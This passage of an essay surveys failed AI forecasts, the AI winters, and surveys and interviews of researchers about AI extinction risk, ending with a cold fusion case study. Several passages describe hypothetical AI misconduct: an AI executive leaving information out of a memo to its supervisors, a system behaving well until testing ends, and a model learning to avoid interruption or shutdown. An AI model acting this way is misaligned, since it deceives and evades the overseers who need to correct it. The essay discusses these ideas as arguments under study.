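An extra layer removes the difficulty. One unit can switch on when at least one input is 1, another when both are, and a final unit when the first is on and the second is off. But researchers in 1969 had no widely known and effective way to train networks with several layers. Minsky and Papert suspected that adding layers would lead nowhere, but they presented this as an intuitive judgement and did not prove it.

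The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, who published a study of the controversy in 1996, argued that the proofs alone did not settle it, because researchers could interpret them in different ways. The view that neural networks were finished became the official one as a rival approach, which programmed computers with explicit symbols and rules, gained money and authority. Minsky and Papert worked within that rival approach. After neural networks revived in the 1980s, people in the field began to tell the story differently.

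If an academic from another field heard in 1975 that two mathematically minded experts had shown neural networks to be a dead end, he had good reason to believe it, because a proof is about the strongest evidence there is. The theorem proved less than that, but to find this out he would have had to read the book or ask someone who still worked on the subject, and few people did. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks with many layers, so the experts' verdict was a false negative. It may have delayed these systems less than this suggests, since the computers of 1970 were far too slow to train anything similar.

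### Winters in some places and booms in others

Historians disagree about when the first AI winter began, and whether the 1970s were a winter at all. Some of the histories that Muehlhauser read date it to about 1973, when Lighthill's report appeared and the American military research agency DARPA cut its AI spending. Russell and Norvig describe "a dose of reality" between 1966 and 1973. But Nils Nilsson, who had led AI research at Stanford Research Institute, calls the decade from roughly 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", because the promise of useful applications kept total funding up. Danny Hillis, who first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, remembered that it was in a state of "explosive growth", and said the problems looked harder a few years later.

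These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the damage was limited to particular fields and countries. American research on machine translation lost most of its support after 1966, as did work on neural networks after 1969 and AI research at many British universities after 1973, while other researchers found plenty of money. Not every cut reflected a bad reputation. The Mansfield Amendment required DARPA to fund research with a military purpose, which made basic research harder to fund whether or not anyone had made rash promises about it.

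A field can also have money without much respect. In 1976, near the start of Nilsson's boom, the AI researcher Drew McDermott wrote that AI had "always been on the border of respectability, and therefore on the border of crackpottery". He added that many critics thought it had crossed the border. The word "always" suggests that failed forecasts were not the only cause of AI's poor reputation. Some scientists would probably have thought a project to build thinking machines slightly mad even if its founders had never predicted when it would succeed.

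### The researchers who warned of an "AI Winter"

The next boom was in *expert systems*, programs that applied a specialist's knowledge to a narrow task. One called R1 helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computer orders, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Russell and Norvig write that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. The Alvey report restored the British funding that had disappeared after the Lighthill report.

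Many senior researchers were uneasy about this success. In 1982 Patrick Winston, of MIT, told Fortune magazine that when money had been scarce, AI researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". He feared that a new fad would raise romantic expectations and end in disappointment, "as happened before". If he was right, cutting a field's funding to punish exaggeration may lead to more of it, at least from the researchers who stay and have to compete for the remaining money.

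The phrase "AI Winter" comes from a panel discussion in 1984, close to the height of the boom. McDermott, the moderator, spoke of a "deep unease" among people who had been in AI for more than about four years. They worried that expectations were too high and would "eventually result in disaster". He wanted researchers to prevent an AI Winter by disciplining themselves and educating the public. The researchers who introduced the phrase were trying to restrain the field's promises, though people now use it mostly to mock those promises.

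This advice was difficult to follow, because most of the harm from an exaggerated claim falls on other people. Suppose a field has 100 research groups, and when one group exaggerates, it gains 5 units of funding but every group, including that one, loses 1 unit of credibility. The group has a net gain of 4 units, while the field as a whole loses 95. Every group has the same incentive, and if they all exaggerate, each gains 5 units and loses 100. Experienced researchers can foresee this but cannot stop a newcomer or a company with something to sell from exaggerating.

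In the late 1980s the market collapsed for the specialised computers that ran many expert systems, and many AI companies failed. The programs had some use, as R1's savings show, but companies had expected them to do much more than they could.

Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the 1980s was mainly about these narrow commercial programs, not human-level AI. Even the 1982 Fortune article, which began by comparing true machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, went on to describe how hard it was to get simple programs to work. The collapse is therefore evidence about how companies sell software, and only weak evidence about when a machine might match a person. Someone who counts it as another failed forecast of human-level AI is confusing these two records.

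### Did researchers avoid the name, or the subject?

According to many accounts of the period, researchers stopped calling their work AI and chose safer names, such as machine learning or informatics. This is plausible, but the evidence is largely later recollection. People who used statistics to find patterns in data may also have chosen "machine learning" because it described their work better, rather than out of embarrassment. A letter or grant application from the time in which someone explained the choice would be much stronger evidence.

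The Academy's covering letter of 1966 comes fairly close, though it concerns a neighbouring subject. Its officials asked Pierce for a statement about computational linguistics "as distinct from automatic language translation". They wanted to protect computational linguistics because they could see that it might be harmed by the discredited field with which it shared researchers and sponsors. But the officials were science administrators acting in public, and their letter doesn't show that any researcher concealed what he was working on.

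There is better evidence that researchers stopped talking about human-level AI. In a large collection of published forecasts, Muehlhauser found only three individual predictions of it from 1971 to 1992, two of them by the roboticist Hans Moravec. He knows of no expert survey on the question between 1972 and 2005. In a history that Muehlhauser quotes, Daniel Crevier says that older researchers gradually realised their timetable had been far too optimistic, and that some of them warned younger colleagues against overclaiming when the field revived.

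Their silence has at least two possible explanations. Some may have thought human-level AI was possible within a few decades but kept quiet for fear of sounding like the enthusiasts of the 1960s, as Morris's model would predict. Others may have thought it too distant to be worth discussing. McDermott's appeal for discipline shows that researchers openly worried about the field's reputation. But he was asking people not to promise too much, which is different from asking them to hide what they believed. An academic in another field could not have told from the silence alone which explanation was right.

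### "AI forecasts are always too optimistic"

Many people drew a simple lesson from this history, that predictions about AI always promise too much too soon. The evidence often comes from a collection of forecasts that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation concerned with AI risk, started. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed the collection in 2012 and found that many forecasters expected human-level AI in about 15 to 25 years. They also found that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

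Muehlhauser examined a version with 65 forecasts and found that most came from a few groups:

| Source | Forecasts |
| --- | --- |
| The earliest AI scientists, before 1971 | 5 |
| A close-knit group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s | 18 |
| People whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012 | 23 |
| Others | 29, probably a misprint for 19 |

The printed numbers add up to 75. If the last one should be 19, the total is 65 and the three named groups make up 71 per cent of it, which matches Muehlhauser's statement that they account for about 70 per cent.

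The 1990s futurists discussed the future of AI with one another on the same mailing lists, so their agreement counts for less than 18 independent opinions would. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had co-founded MIRI, whose contractors assembled the original collection. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included a historian and a winner of the Fields Medal in mathematics, but he published most of the interviews on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser suspects that people with other contacts, for instance in machine learning, would have found quite different forecasts. He advises against drawing strong conclusions from any pattern in the collection.

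Even a perfectly representative collection of forecasts could mislead, because nobody can show that a forecast was too late until the event has happened. Suppose that 100 people each predict a different year for some invention, from 1981 to 2080, and that it arrives in 2031. Their average is almost exactly right. But anyone who checks at the end of 2020 will find that 40 predictions have failed, all of them because they were too early. The predictions that were too late won't look wrong until 2031. A list of expired forecasts of human-level AI would therefore look over-optimistic even if the forecasters had no bias.

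This doesn't excuse Simon and Minsky. All their deadlines have passed, so there are no later ones to balance the failures, and the right date for chess is known. Their record shows that some confident people were wrong about specific things. Questions with definite answers on a fixed date are a better test of whether AI experts are usually too optimistic, because a forecast can prove too low as easily as too high.

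### Recent forecasts and what happened

Optimists have kept making mistakes. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, gives two examples about self-driving cars. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, described self-driving in 2015 as almost "a solved problem", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said in 2017 that it was possible "right now". Driverless taxis reached some cities only years later. Both men had products to sell, so listeners could have discounted their claims. That is less true of Geoffrey Hinton, one of the researchers who had kept neural networks alive through their unpopular years. He said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because machines would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still train and employ radiologists. Part of his mistake was to treat reading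 images as the whole job.

But when researchers began to ask for forecasts with numbers and dates, many of the answers were too cautious. A 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog about AI, describes a 2021 contest in which people with strong forecasting records predicted scores on two demanding tests for June 2022. On MMLU, which has exam questions from many subjects, they expected the best program to improve from 44 to 57 per cent, and it reached 68. On MATH, which has problems from school mathematics competitions, they expected about 13 per cent and thought anything above 20 extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50.

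The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, held a tournament later in 2022 in which forecasters and AI experts answered questions about the same tests. The experts apparently did reasonably well, although experts are often suspected of exaggerating the prospects of their own field. The forecasters, who had the best general track records, again expected too little progress, perhaps because they habitually expect slow change, which serves them well on most other subjects.

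Larger surveys of AI researchers show errors in both directions. In 2016, they overestimated progress in games and robotics and underestimated it in language and programming. In a mid-2022 survey, they thought it would be years before a program could write an essay for a high school history class, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do it within months.

The most recent of these comparisons covers 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, helped to analyse a survey in which 421 people made predictions for the end of that year:

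| | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine learning research tasks (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics problems | 40 per cent | 40.7 per cent |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60 per cent | 72.6 per cent |
| Cybench, cybersecurity competition tasks | 62 per cent | 82 per cent |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88 per cent | 80.9 per cent |
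| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2 per cent | 0.6 per cent |

The respondents were not leading experts. Most had heard of the survey through social media or a newsletter, and of the 73 per cent with some experience of AI, four in five had five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They were as likely as anyone to be influenced by hype, yet they predicted only about half the actual revenue. An outdated starting figure explains some, but not most, of this error. Even if they had started from the right figure and assumed that revenue would triple, which was near the top of the range many of them had in mind, they would have predicted about $19 billion.

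Several respondents underestimated scores on Cybench, a test of hacking, because they overestimated how reluctant companies would be to publish high scores that could hurt their reputations and attract more scrutiny. Respondents also gave a median probability of 30 per cent that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help people make chemical, biological or similar weapons. OpenAI did raise it, and Epoch AI counts this among the risks that forecasters underestimated. But one result is very weak evidence against a forecast of 30 per cent.

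Those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about the coming year than those who expected them later, so short-term accuracy is weak evidence of who is right over the longer term. Progress on tests is also easier to extrapolate than social effects, for which there is less data.

An academic who had learned from the AI winters to discount every forecast would have misjudged some of these forecasts. If she had halved the improvement that forecasters predicted in 2021, she would have expected a score of 50.5 per cent on MMLU and been wrong by 17.5 points, while the forecasters were wrong by 11. The same rule would have made the 2025 forecast of public concern more accurate, and a longer deadline would have made Hinton's forecast more accurate. A discount like this should be based on past forecasts about similar questions, and forecasts about 1960s chess programs are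 a poor guide to how a language model will do in an exam.

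## Surveys and interviews: how AI researchers have received claims about AI risk

In the 2000s and 2010s, most of the people who argued that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe worked outside mainstream machine learning. Yudkowsky, the co-founder of MIRI, had no academic post, and Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the idea to a wide audience, was a philosopher at Oxford. The textbook author Stuart Russell was an exception. Machine learning researchers could check claims about existing programs, but these claims were about machines that nobody had built. They knew more about the subject than most people, but they still had to decide, partly from social cues, whether the arguments deserved their time.

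### Ninety-seven conversations in 2022

In February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT appeared, Vael Gates interviewed 97 machine learning researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates chose 92 of them from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences. Of those interviewed, 76 per cent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 per cent had heard of *AI alignment*, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want.

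Gates asked them about two arguments. The first, the alignment argument, is that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second is that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them. Gates gave the example of an AI chief executive that needs human approval for its plans. It might leave some information out of a memo to its supervisors to improve its chances of achieving its goal.

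Of the 95 people who gave any answer, 55 said at some point that the alignment argument was valid, and 58 said at some point that it was invalid. At least 18 must therefore have said both, so at most 37 accepted the argument without also rejecting it. Some of those who said both may have changed their minds as they talked, or accepted one part of the argument and not another.

Thirty of the 55 researchers interviewed had not heard of AI alignment before. They could hardly have been following a consensus they didn't know about, so the argument itself probably persuaded some of them. But the interviewer was friendly and plainly took the argument seriously, so some may have agreed out of politeness.

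The analysts warn that one person sorted most of the answers into categories and nobody checked all of the sorting. They also warn that Gates skipped some questions when a researcher seemed unconvinced or frustrated. For example, 13 of the 55 people who answered a question about working on alignment were potentially interested, but Gates tended not to ask people who had rejected the arguments, so the share among all 97 would probably have been lower.

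Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Fifty-one per cent said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said they had done something new at work because of it. People who had not accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who had, so the 51 per cent is not simply the share Gates persuaded. None of the 13 who had expressed interest in alignment research reported doing anything new.

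Researchers who accepted both arguments tended to work at higher-ranked universities (a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people) and to have more citations. Well-established people may risk less by taking an interest in a disreputable claim, or they may have heard it discussed more often. The analysts examined many correlations without correcting for the number they tried, so this one could also be due to chance.

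### Does ignorance explain the doubts?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines the beliefs behind experts' disagreements about AI risk. P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine learning papers, and received 111 responses.

Seventy-seven per cent of respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Yet 42 per cent agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away to be worth worrying about. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. If everyone answered both questions, at least 19 per cent agreed with both statements. These respondents may have had other catastrophes in mind, such as terrorists using simpler systems. It is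 also easy to agree that researchers in general should be concerned, because agreeing commits nobody to any action.

The least concerned respondents also knew the least about AI safety concepts. Among respondents who knew *scalable oversight* (methods of supervising AI systems that become more capable than people), 15 per cent agreed that we can always just turn AI off if it behaves badly, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

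Unfamiliarity with AI safety terms doesn't show why researchers doubt the risk, because people who find a subject implausible have little reason to read about it. Astronomers know fewer astrological terms than astrologers do, but that isn't why they doubt astrology. Field's most worried respondents also knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning, so the same reasoning could be used to say that ignorance of machine learning causes worry.

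The relationship was also weak. Familiarity with *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of intelligent systems to pursue subgoals such as self-preservation whatever their main goal, had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5 per cent of the variation in that belief. Much of the correlation could come from the AI safety researchers in the sample, most of whom Field recruited through an AI safety fellowship. There were only seven or eight of them, judging by the published percentages and averages, but they worried far more than the other respondents. If they also rated their familiarity two points higher on the five-point scale, I estimate roughly that they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17, even if familiarity made no difference among everyone else.

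Field's abstract makes the respondents look less informed than they were. It gives 21 per cent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the results section this is the share who knew the concept well or fairly well. In a table, 63 per cent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. The remaining 16 per cent must have known a little about it, so at least 37 per cent had heard of it. Some respondents also accepted the idea without knowing its name, since 51 per cent agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control.

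If people doubt AI risk because they know little about it, giving them information should reduce their doubt. Field tested this by randomly assigning respondents one of four short texts. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction, included for comparison. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the texts had similar effects. Only 87 people got that far, or about 22 for each text, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. A few minutes' reading also does little to make up for years of unfamiliarity.

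### Which authors researchers liked

Respondents found Russell's text the most convincing of the four. Russell is eminent in AI, but his text also contained different arguments from the others, so this result can't show whether his reputation made it more convincing.

The same difficulty affects an earlier pilot study. In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (2022), Gates and Collin Burns asked 28 machine learning researchers to rate several introductions to AI safety. The researchers preferred technical texts written for, and usually by, machine learning researchers. Their favourite was a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, who works in the field. They gave low ratings to essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, which were popular with people already worried about AI risk. They often complained that the texts were too philosophical or speculative and offered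 too little empirical evidence.

Readers of the study pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely discussed AI risk. Researchers might have liked it because agreeing with it required them to believe less. One reader proposed giving the same texts to new researchers with the authors' names swapped, much as Huber's team did with the finance paper. Gates agreed that status seemed important but thought they probably lacked the time, money and access to researchers to test its effect. Gates's talk was among the better-liked items even though Gates was not an AI researcher, so an outsider could get a hearing by discussing what this audience cared about.

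### Thousands of researchers, and one who refused

The largest body of evidence comes from AI Impacts, a research group whose surveys Katja Grace has led since 2016. Her team asks authors at leading AI conferences, among other things, how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents, and the median answer to this question was 5 per cent.

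Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey questions and declined to answer them. He told Scientific American ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not all researchers expect. He thought people could use almost any answer to such questions to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risk carefully, and wanted funding for people who would.

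Other researchers objected too. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell, of the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she doesn't usually answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that the survey attracted junior people and people eager to be heard. Some critics pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that is very concerned about AI risk.

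Grace answers several of these criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most respondents could not have been attracted by the questions about extinction. About 95 per cent of those who answered one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Only 10 per cent had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. When Grace's team counted only respondents who had thought about these effects a little or very little, the median estimate was still 5 per cent.

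People who could hardly remember thinking about the question gave the same answer as everyone else. This is good evidence against the charge that activists inflated the median, but it strengthens Dietterich's objection. On Hardwig's account, a layman who defers to experts relies on them to have done the necessary inquiry, and many of these experts had not. Grace calls the numbers rough guesses. She thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the common claim that nobody working in AI was worried.

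Self-selection can have a large effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave a median estimate of between 40 and 60 per cent beforehand, on a question adapted from Grace's. But people who choose to attend such an event are far more selected than researchers who answer a vague email. Selection could also work in the other direction, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that surveys of researchers may attract people who are optimistic about their field.

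### The newest survey

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the main results. AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled to 10 per cent.

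The median's doubling from 5 to 10 per cent exaggerates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from one to the next when only a few people change their answers. In 2024, 51 per cent of respondents across three versions of the question put the risk at 10 per cent or more. If two in every hundred respondents had answered below 10 per cent instead, the median would have been below 10 again. The average rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent.

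If people who put the risk at 10 per cent or more were also twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share of the field would be 34 per cent instead of 51. That would be a serious error, but a third of researchers would still have an estimate that most people would find alarming.

The same respondents were split on what pace of AI progress would make them most optimistic about the next five years, with 34 per cent choosing a faster pace, 34 per cent a slower one and 29 per cent the current one. Seventy-two per cent wanted more AI safety research. More were seriously concerned about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about powerful AI with badly chosen goals (46 per cent). Portfolio also mentions a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. The two surveys' results are compatible, because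 a researcher can put the risk of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about problems that are already happening.

Forecasts of when machines will be able to do people's work give some support to Dietterich's doubts about careful analysis. Respondents gave an even chance by 2042 when asked about machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but not until 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, it is hard to see why the second should take 56 years longer. The researchers who ran the survey don't know how much of the gap comes from the wording.

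### When eminent insiders spoke up

In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton left Google, saying he wanted to talk freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month he and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were among the signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. The one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers said they wanted to make such concerns easier to voice.

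On Scharfstein and Stein's model, signing the statement was fairly safe, because anyone who proved wrong would be wrong alongside two of the most famous people in the field. The statement also gave no probability, date or mechanism, so someone who put the risk at 1 per cent could sign it as honestly as someone who put it at 50, and no later event could easily prove either of them wrong. As a result, readers can't learn much from the number of signatures about how worried the signatories were.

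The statements of September 2026 were more specific. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects some of the responses:

| Researcher | Estimated risk | Conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic | More than 10 per cent | Extinction within a decade |
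| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50 per cent | Extinction, no period given |
| Marcus Williams of OpenAI (as reported) | 70 per cent | Extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These numbers are answers to different questions, so averaging them would make no sense. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, in International Business Times, quotes Hinton as calling a 10 per cent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

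Coxon also claimed that executives chose moderate words for the press but expressed fear in private. If he is right, these companies' public statements understated what their leaders believed. But he is one former employee with a strong opinion, and outsiders would find his claim hard to check. AI Impacts' surveys can't be used to check it either, because Grace's team draws its sample from conferences where researchers at the leading companies now publish less.

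An outsider should also ask what these people stand to gain. Some suspect AI companies of calling their products dangerous to make them sound powerful, and Coxon denied that the fears were a marketing stunt. That suspicion is reasonable about a company's advertising, but it doesn't explain well why an employee would leave and accuse the company of acting irresponsibly.

### Prestige, arguments or capabilities

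AI researchers might have become more concerned because they trusted Hinton and Bengio, because they found the arguments convincing, or because they saw what new systems could do. AI Impacts' surveys help a little in choosing between these explanations:

| When researchers answered | Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | Since the previous survey |
| --- | --- | --- |
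| 2016 | By 2061 | |
| June to August 2022 | By 2059 | Steady progress in language models |
| October 2023 | By 2047 | ChatGPT and GPT-4; Hinton's warning; the extinction statement |
| December 2024 | By 2042 | Further models; continued public debate |

AI Impacts surveyed researchers shortly before ChatGPT appeared (*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022) and again five months after the extinction statement (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The new systems and the warnings from eminent figures both came between the surveys, so the surveys' timing can't show how much each influenced the answers.

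Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecast of when machines would match people 12 years earlier. But their median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, was the same in October 2023 as in 2016. If many researchers had deferred to Hinton and Bengio, their estimates of the risk should have risen, because the two men were warning about risk. The new systems were more obviously relevant to how soon machines would match people than to whether such machines would be dangerous, so this pattern fits a reaction to visible capabilities better than deference to prestige.

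This evidence isn't conclusive, because a median can hide changes among people well above or below it. Grace's team also widened its invitations from two publication venues to six in 2023, though the answers about extinction were similar. Prestige may have affected what researchers said in public more than what they believed, which an anonymous survey would not detect. For example, somebody who had privately put the risk at 5 per cent since 2016 might have begun to say so publicly only after Hinton spoke about the risk.

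The effect of the arguments is harder to assess. Thirty of Gates's interviewees accepted the alignment argument without having heard of the subject before, which suggests that hearing the argument can matter. But the median risk estimate was already 5 per cent in 2016, and in 2023 it was 5 per cent even among people who had hardly thought about the risk. Many of them can't have reached that number by studying the arguments. People may say 5 per cent when they think something is unlikely but don't feel able to rule it out.

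Studies designed for this purpose would provide better evidence. Researchers could measure the effect of prestige by swapping the authors' names, as the reader of Gates's pilot study proposed. They could show some people a demonstration of a new system and others a summary of the arguments, then ask both groups about risk. They could also survey the same panel every month, which would help separate the effects of new systems and famous warnings when the two arrive at different times. To find out whether an endorsement affects belief or only candour, they could randomly assign people to give signed or anonymous estimates. If the gap between the two shrank after an endorsement while the anonymous estimates stayed the same, the endorsement would have made people more willing to state their views but not changed those views.

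The only survey of researchers since the September 2026 statements is weaker evidence. Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written AI papers between 1 and 9 October. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report, 30.4 per cent thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent thought it not at all plausible. More than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems, according to Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, which seems to describe the same survey. The sample is small, there is no earlier round for comparison, and a "major risk" could mean much less than extinction. The respondents also answered just after weeks of alarming statements and new capabilities.

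### Prophecy and crying wolf

Some sceptics say that warnings about AI resemble religious prophecy. In both, a small group announces that the world may soon end, says that a superior being will decide everyone's fate, and urges people to change their ways in time. Many groups have made such predictions and the world has not ended, so the base rate of their coming true looks very low.

The resemblance is a weak social cue, because any true warning of a global disaster would also have to describe a terrible event and ask people to act before it was too late, as warnings about nuclear war do. The record of failed predictions is also less informative than it looks, because nobody would be left to add a correct prediction of human extinction to it.

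But the comparison to prophets does raise a fair question about evidence. A prophet asks to be believed because of who he is or what he has seen, whereas a researcher should be able to say which experiments would make her more or less worried, and let others run them. People who can't do this deserve less trust, whether or not their warnings sound religious.

The related charge of crying wolf is that past alarms about AI were false, so people should ignore new ones. Critics sometimes cite the failed forecasts of Simon and Minsky. Those forecasts are a reason to distrust predictions that advanced AI will arrive soon, but they were promises about what machines would do, not warnings, and they tell us little about whether such machines would be safe. A warning about machines that don't exist yet can't already have proved to be a false alarm. The charge is stronger against someone who gave a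 date that has passed, or who repeats the same warning about each new model.

These warnings will be difficult to judge fairly. If Hubinger is right that there is a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade, there is still a 90 per cent chance that humanity will survive to 2036, when people could accuse him of raising a false alarm. On the figures in the earlier example of careful warners and alarmists, ten quiet years should lower the probability that he is careful only from 50 to 47 per cent. Williams gave a much higher figure, so three quiet years without regulation or a slowdown should lower the probability that he is careful to 23 per cent. If governments did regulate AI or companies did slow down, Williams's forecast would not apply, and nobody could say whether he had been right.

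The careful warner in that example came out slightly ahead on average because events sometimes proved her right. But if a warning of extinction is correct, nobody will be left to credit the person who gave it, so even perfectly fair listeners can only lower their opinion of her, unless smaller disasters support her warning first. AI researchers therefore have a real reason to fear criticism, as Caviola and colleagues found they do. For the same reason, it is more useful for people who warn of extinction to predict smaller events that should happen first if they are right.

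### Objections on the merits

Many researchers reject claims about AI risk for reasons unrelated to who makes them. Some of Gates's interviewees expected developers to solve alignment problems in the normal course of their work, with testing before release and human supervision afterwards, which is how engineers make most technology safe. The usual reply is that testing works only if dangerous behaviour shows up in the tests, and a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goals would have a reason to behave well until the tests were over. A sceptic can answer that this assumes the system has stable goals and understands its situation well, which is part of what the argument is supposed to prove.

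Other researchers don't think AI systems will have goals of their own. Thirty-seven per cent of Field's respondents agreed that future AI would consist of tools without their own goals. One wrote that existing language models had "no intrinsic motivations or objectives" and lacked the reasoning ability to produce new knowledge. AI systems have since produced new mathematics, which counts against the second claim but doesn't refute the first. The reply to the first is that a machine trained to complete long tasks may learn to avoid interruptions, because an interrupted task fails, even if the machine has no will to live. Experiments are needed to find out whether real systems will do this reliably enough to be dangerous.

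Whether AGI is too far off to worry about depends on how long it would take to make it safe. If safety research needed 20 years, AGI expected in 2042 would already be too close. But only 27 per cent of Field's respondents thought that existing machine learning methods could produce AGI. If AGI comes from very different methods, some of today's safety research may not apply to it.

Van Erven's complaint about the missing mechanism is also serious. Hinton has offered several mechanisms, including AI-designed viruses, cyberattacks and manipulating people through conversation. Each could plausibly do great harm, but showing that any of them would kill everyone requires a further argument, and sceptics are entitled to ask for it.

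Van Erven also argues that talk of extinction draws attention away from urgent current problems. Grace replies that the different concerns together make a stronger case for caution. She is right that a person can hold both concerns, as most of her respondents seem to. But money and political attention are limited, so a government that gives more to one problem may well give less to another. Van Erven's objection could be correct even if the risk of extinction is real, because it is about priorities.

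## Two case reports: cold fusion and mathematics produced by AI

Scientists can test cold fusion today and mathematicians can check a proof, but nobody can yet run an experiment to find out whether a future machine would cause human extinction. A computer can sometimes check a proof within hours, while a laboratory may search for cold fusion for years, find nothing and still not have refuted it.

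### What Fleischmann and Pons claimed

Martin Fleischmann was one of the most distinguished electrochemists of his day when he and Stanley Pons held a press conference at the University of Utah on 23 March 1989. They had passed an electric current through heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, a form with an extra neutron. Their cathode, or negative electrode, was palladium, a metal that absorbs a lot of hydrogen. They reported more heat than any chemical reaction could explain and concluded that deuterium nuclei were fusing inside the metal. According to the Caltech physicist David Goodstein, quoted by Messinger and colleagues, Fleischmann and Pons feared that a competitor at nearby Brigham Young University would publish first.

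Physicists had good reasons for doubt before anyone repeated the experiment. Deuterium nuclei repel each other and normally fuse only at enormous temperatures. When they do fuse, they leave evidence. An ordinary fusion of two deuterium nuclei releases about 5.8 × 10⁻¹³ joules on average, so one watt of heat requires

1 / (5.8 × 10⁻¹³) ≈ 1.7 × 10¹²

fusions a second. About half of these should each release a neutron, or more than 800 billion neutrons a second. Anyone who spent an hour beside such an apparatus would probably receive a fatal dose of radiation, yet Fleischmann and Pons were unharmed. Their supporters therefore have to argue that nuclei fuse differently inside palladium than they do anywhere else.

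Nathan Lewis, also of Caltech, objected to the experiment itself, arguing that hot spots in the cell could have distorted the temperature readings, that the palladium might have stored chemical energy and released it later, and that there were too few control experiments. Goodstein thought Lewis and his colleagues had ended cold fusion as mainstream science by 1 May, at a meeting in Baltimore less than six weeks after the press conference.

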